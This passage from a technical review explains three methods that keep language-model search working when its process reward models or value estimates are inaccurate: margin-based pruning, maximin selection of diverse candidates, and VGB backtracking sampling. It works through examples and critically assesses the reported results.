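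Nobody knows $L$ in practice, so Qian and colleagues use practice problems to choose a margin. They run the search without their pruning rule, then check the finished solutions to find which candidates led to success. At each decision with at least one such candidate, they record how far the highest-rated one fell below the top rating. They set the margin to cover the largest of these gaps in 95% of such problems. The search then keeps every candidate rated within that margin of the top rating.

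In one example from the Game of 24, the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8. Two opening steps that can't lead to 24 have average ratings of 82 and 80. The step 8 / 8 = 1, which leaves 4, 7 and 1, has an average of 76, although it leads to 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. Keeping only the top two steps loses the solution, while keeping every step within a margin of six or more points of the top rating preserves it. The method measures how wrong the ratings tend to be and prunes less when they are unreliable, but it doesn't correct them.

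The 95% guarantee applies when the original search runs on new problems that resemble the practice ones and encounters a successful candidate. Pruning changes which states the search visits later, and the guarantee doesn't cover those states. Qian and colleagues therefore tested the whole system on three tasks (the Game of 24, block-stacking and planning with software tools), using five search methods and budgets of 100 to 500 model requests.

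Across all the tests, the rule saved 6% to 9% of requests and 7% to 10% of tokens. Average success rose by 1.1 percentage points at the smallest budget (95% interval 0.3 to 1.9) and by 0.2 points at the largest, where the interval included zero. Success rose by 1 to 3 points on block-stacking but fell by 1 to 2 points on the Game of 24. With a different language model as the scorer, the rule still saved requests and tokens but no longer improved success. The method is more useful for saving compute at little risk than for solving more problems. It also needs four ratings per candidate, and a new set of checked practice problems for each combination of scorer, search method and task.

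### Keeping candidates that differ

Joo and Klabjan designed their maximin method for scoring errors that similar texts share. These errors can fill an ordinary beam with versions of one overrated idea. MRS.Q takes the minimum over several value functions, which catches errors where the functions disagree. The maximin method needs only one scorer, but it relies on the assumption that errors vary smoothly from text to text.

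It measures similarity by comparing the PRM's internal representations of the unfinished solutions. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$, which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones. From all the candidates, the method chooses a set $S$ of fixed size that maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is the PRM's score and $B$ limits how large the smooth errors can be. Joo and Klabjan proved that the second term is exactly the most by which such errors could inflate the set's total score. The method therefore chooses the set with the best guaranteed total, and the name maximin refers to this maximum of a minimum.

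Suppose a beam has room for two candidates. Two versions of one idea score 0.80 and 0.79 and have a similarity of 0.95. A different idea scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. Ordinary beam search keeps the two versions of the first idea. The maximin method with $B = 0.3$ values that pair at $1.59 - 0.59 = 1.00$ and the first version plus the different idea at $1.50 - 0.44 = 1.06$, so it keeps the second pair.

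If the set contains only one candidate, the penalty is $B$ whichever candidate it is, so the method picks the one with the highest score. The method can keep a viable path in the beam, but it doesn't protect against scoring errors when the system chooses a single final answer.

The calculation adds only 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates. In Joo and Klabjan's experiments comparing beam search with best-of-N, the maximin method was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 settings and never worse than best-of-N with the same PRM. With Phi-3.5-mini as the policy and 64 candidates, it solved 70.2% of MATH-500 problems, about four percentage points more than either of the other two methods.

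Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search. In their main table, the average improvement is about two percentage points. The relative figure is much larger because of the small AIME competition sets, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as a gain of 88%.

They also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 lowered ordinary search's accuracy by a relative 16.9% and maximin's by 5.4%. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as PRM scores often do, noise of that size leaves the ranking almost random. Ordinary search lost only about a sixth of its accuracy, which suggests that the ranking had contributed little. The comparison is rough because the paper gives ordinary search's noise-free accuracy as 76% in one place and 71% in another.

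On the same 100 problems, accuracy ranged from 71% to 78% across four fixed values of $B$ between 0.03 and 1. Joo and Klabjan's rule, which raises $B$ when the PRM's scores vary widely within a solution, gave 79%. They describe the rule as a way to scale the penalty, not as an estimate of the true error. If a PRM gave every step of a wrong solution the same high score, the rule would make $B$ small when it should be large.

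### Going back to an earlier step

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* replaces maximization with sampling. Its method, VGB, is designed to sample correct solutions in the same proportions as the policy would write them. With an exact value function, a system can do this in a single pass by choosing each step with probability proportional to $\pi(a\mid s)\,V(s,a)$, where $V(s,a)$ is the value after taking the step. With learned estimates, small errors add up over a long solution.

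In one of the paper's examples, the policy writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a solution fails if it contains a *c*. A correct sampler should write *a* and *b* equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%, the single-pass sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. After 1,000 letters, it has written *a* about 524 times instead of 500, which is 1.5 standard deviations too many.

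VGB can go back as well as forward. From a state $s$, it moves to a next step with weight $\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s,a)$ or returns to the previous state with weight $\hat V(s)$, where $\hat V$ is the learned estimate. Suppose VGB has just taken the overrated step C, which has an estimate of 0.80, and the estimates for the steps after C average 0.10. It then goes back with probability 0.80/0.90, or 89%. If the later estimates also average 0.80, it is equally likely to go back or forward.

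The method still produces the right proportions because errors at intermediate states cancel. If we multiply all the weights at a state by the probability that the policy writes the text up to that point, the weight for moving between two neighboring states is the same in both directions. In a random walk with this symmetry, the share of time spent at a state is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A finished solution $y$ connects only to the state before it, so its share is proportional to $\pi(y)\,\hat V(y)$, which doesn't depend on the intermediate estimates. If an exact check supplies $\hat V(y)$ as 1 or 0, the walk spends no time at wrong solutions.

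Those estimates do affect how long the walk takes. Even with a perfect scorer, going back has the same total weight as going forward, so the walk wanders and needs on the order of $H^2$ moves for a solution of $H$ steps. It must also happen to stop on a finished solution, which adds another factor of about $H$ in the basic version. If no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of $k$, the guaranteed number of moves grows with $k^4$. For step C, rated 0.80 with a true value of 0.10, $k$ is 8 and $k^4$ is 4,096. A confident mistake could therefore add many moves, although this is an upper limit.

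When the final check is also a learned estimate, no method can guarantee the right proportions. The paper proves a weaker result for this case, under a condition on the scorer's average error. For most of the solutions VGB should find, its probability of producing each one is too low by at most a factor proportional to the solution's length.

Sampling can also beat maximization when the only aim is to get the highest reward. In another example from the paper, a solution is a string of 20 zeros and ones. Opening with 1 guarantees a reward of about 0.002. Opening with 0 earns a reward of 1, but only if the last ten digits are all 0. Random continuations meet that condition about once in 1,000 times, so the exact average value of opening with 0 is half that of opening with 1. A beam search that keeps up to 512 candidates therefore drops every string that opens with 0 and ends with a reward of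 0.002. A sampler that chooses digits in proportion to the same values opens with 0 a third of the time. After that opening, it never picks a 1 for any of the last ten digits, because doing so has a value of zero, so its average reward is at least one third.

The VGB experiments used small models and simple tasks. In one, a language model had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed correctly. VGB gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than sampling methods that made about as many model calls. In another, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the correct distribution than those from single-pass sampling, but the mix of data types was no better. Most of the benefits required extra computation, and none of the experiments involved mathematical reasoning, the main use of PRM-guided search.
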